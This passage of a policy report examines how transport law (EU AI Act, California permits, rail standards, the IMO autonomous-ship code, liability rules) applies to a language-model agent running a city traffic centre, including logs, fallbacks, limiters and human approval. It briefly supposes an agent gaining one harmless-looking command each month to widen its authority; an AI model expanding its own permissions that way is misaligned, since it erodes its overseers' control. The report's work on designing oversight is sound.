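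The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false or incomplete safety information. Under such a law, Cruise could have been prosecuted for not disclosing the dragging, even if it had filed no false written report.

#### The US and California

No US federal agency approves an automated car before it goes on sale. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can make them recall unsafe vehicles, as it did with Cruise and Waymo. Its guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency began updating that guidance in July 2026, and possible chapters include safety management, emergency responders and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

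California goes further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and a separate utilities regulator controls passenger services. Companies testing cars with no driver must maintain a communication link to a remote operator. From July 2026, state law AB 1777 also requires companies to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency services, and lets officials send an electronic order that keeps a whole fleet out of an area. This is one of the few rules anywhere that deals with many vehicles at once. It would have helped more in the December 2025 blackout than another rule about how a single car handles a traffic light that has lost power.

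### Rail

Railways grade automation by who runs the train. At Grade 1, a driver controls the train under automatic protection. At Grade 2, the train runs automatically between stations while a driver watches the track and handles emergencies. At Grade 3, an attendant on board replaces the driver, and Grade 4 needs no staff on the train. A grade does not show that the equipment is safe or cover the software that decides which train goes first at a junction.

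European suppliers generally build rail signalling to the safety standards EN 50126 and EN 50129, which rank safety functions by integrity level. At the highest level, which is normal for interlocking, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

No trial of a language model could show that it meets the interlocking standard's limit of about 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If an agent ran for 90 days (2,160 hours) without a dangerous failure, its failure rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as 3/2,160, or about one in 720 hours. That is roughly 140,000 times the limit. The practical option is to restrict the agent to requesting routes from an interlocking that already meets the standard.

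Adding the agent would still be a change to the railway. A binding EU method, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires whoever proposes a technical or operational change to judge whether it is significant for safety. The criteria include the worst credible consequence, novelty, complexity, and how easily staff can monitor and reverse the change. If the change is significant, an independent body assesses how the proposer managed the risks. An agent built on a language model should count as significant on novelty alone, although the company proposing it decides.

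Under this method, the company must also add up recent changes that it had judged too small to matter. This helps protect against an agent that gains one harmless-looking command every month.

The standards would protect much less if the agent could authorise drivers to pass red signals, because safety would then depend on the railway's operating rules and on people following them.

### Ships

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the UN shipping agency IMO, comes closest to treating an AI agent as part of a control chain. It defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", and it requires a ship's documents to state which agent performs each function, which one supervises it and where each agent is.

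The Code covers cargo ships with autonomous or remote functions, even if there is a crew on board. Its main demands are close to the measures the city has already taken:

- The ship needs a defined operational envelope, covering its area, traffic, weather and connectivity.
- If it leaves that envelope, it must enter a fallback state planned and tested in advance. If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback must be available at any time.
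- A human master is always responsible and must have the means to intervene, though the master can be ashore.
- The logs must allow investigators to reconstruct automated decisions. Operators have to keep them for at least 30 days.
- Software updates that could affect security or stability may call for a new survey.

The Code's 30-day minimum for keeping records is short. Waymo detected the first known illegal passing of a school bus 33 days after the date of the faulty software release. Under that minimum, records from the first days after the release could already have been deleted.

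The rule on human control is also hard to meet. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". If a remote operator needs two minutes to understand the situation, a ship at ten knots will travel about 620 metres before the operator takes over, which may be too late in a narrow channel. The Code also calls for "ample time and sufficient information", which an owner can provide only by not using the autonomous functions where events move faster than the operator can respond.

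These rules are voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to gather experience first, adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. A shipowner could reasonably treat the current text as a draft of the mandatory code.

### How the rules treat the traffic-centre agent

For the next year, an EU city could run its agent without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Older laws would still apply, such as the EU directive on road tunnels, which requires a safety officer with independent judgement, but only in tunnels over 500 metres long on the main European network. In the US, federal standards cover what a traffic signal must look like and how drivers should read it, but not whether a language model may choose its timings. The December 2025 cybersecurity guidance addresses AI in control networks,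 but it is only advisory.

Vehicle rules offer little help because the agent is outside the vehicles. Suppose it sets the ring-road speed limit too high in fog and an approved self-driving car speeds up to match. Regulators examining the car might find no defect, since it followed the posted limit, and those examining the road signs would find that they displayed exactly what the traffic centre sent. The fault lies in the agent's choice of limit, which neither the approval for the car nor the one for the signs covered.

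Shipping has a similar gap. The MASS Code lists vessel traffic services, the shore stations that guide ships through busy waters, as third parties. An agent at one of these stations might advise 20 ships at once, but the Code would govern only the ships. Aviation and rail are better placed, since their regulators already oversee control centres as well as vehicles.

A coordinating agent also creates risks that grow with the number of sites, and most approvals do not account for them. Under the Code, however, if regulators have approved a remote centre to control one ship, adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval. The city could likewise require a new safety case before the agent goes from 40 junctions to 400.

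A city does not need to wait until December 2027 to act on Articles 12 and 14. Its logs, checkpoints and fallbacks already cover most of what they require, and the contract can oblige the supplier to provide the rest. If the city signs without those terms, the supplier may have no reason in 2027 to hand over its test results.

### Who may be liable

If the agent closes the wrong tunnel lane, the limiter misses the error, and a driver is badly hurt, four parties might be held responsible, though the result would vary by country.

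The driver would probably sue the city first because it operates the tunnel. A court would ask whether the city took reasonable care. The city would struggle to show this if it had skipped shadow operation or ignored a rising number of blocked commands, and the driver could use the city's own records to prove either failure.

The developer faces stricter rules in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. The older rules apply to agents placed on the market earlier, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. A city that substantially modifies the agent without the developer's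 involvement can become liable as a manufacturer.

The supervisor (the operator on duty) usually has some protection from civil claims because employers generally pay for their employees' negligence. This protection does not extend to criminal charges. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the woman behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

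The public authority that approved or oversaw the system is often the hardest to sue. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that crash victims could not claim damages from the government over how the FAA had certified aircraft. But courts have held the government liable for careless air traffic controllers. With SMART, the FAA would both oversee the system and use it to control air traffic.

In Britain, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. This spares victims some of the dispute over liability, but nothing similar exists for a traffic centre's software.

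*The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, an analysis from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, notes that the Code for autonomous ships does not determine civil or criminal liability. It deals with the conditions under which a person can remain "genuinely responsible" when humans, software and companies share control.

### Can a reviewer take the blame for the system?

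The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a human supervisor with little real control can become a "moral crumple zone". The supervisor can take the blame for an accident and protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The tunnel shows how this could happen. An operator needs about 20 seconds to check a lane closure but has only 11. If the city requires approval anyway, the operator will learn to press the button quickly. After a fatal crash, the log will list the operator as the approver, and it will look as if the city had human oversight and the operator failed at it.

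Defenders of named reviewers point out that courts usually ask what a reasonable person could have done, so an operator who had 11 seconds should have a good defence. They add that a named reviewer has a reason to refuse a bad command, while people who share responsibility tend to leave it to each other.

The reply is right that somebody should be named, but a legal defence does little to help an operator who has to spend two years using it. The Tempe case supports both sides. The operator probably had time to prevent the crash, but investigators also blamed Uber's poor oversight, and she was the only one convicted.

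British law is a better model because it makes the person in the driver's seat responsible only once they could realistically have taken control. While a car is driving itself, that person generally can't be convicted for the way it drives. They lose this protection if they fail to take over when the car signals them to, but the signal has to give them enough time to respond.

The city could copy this in its own procedures. Each approval in the log should show what the operator could see and how many seconds were left. The manager who decides that a command needs approval should sign for both that decision and the timed exercises showing that operators can review the command properly. If the exercises show that operators don't have enough time, the manager should not be able to assign them the review.
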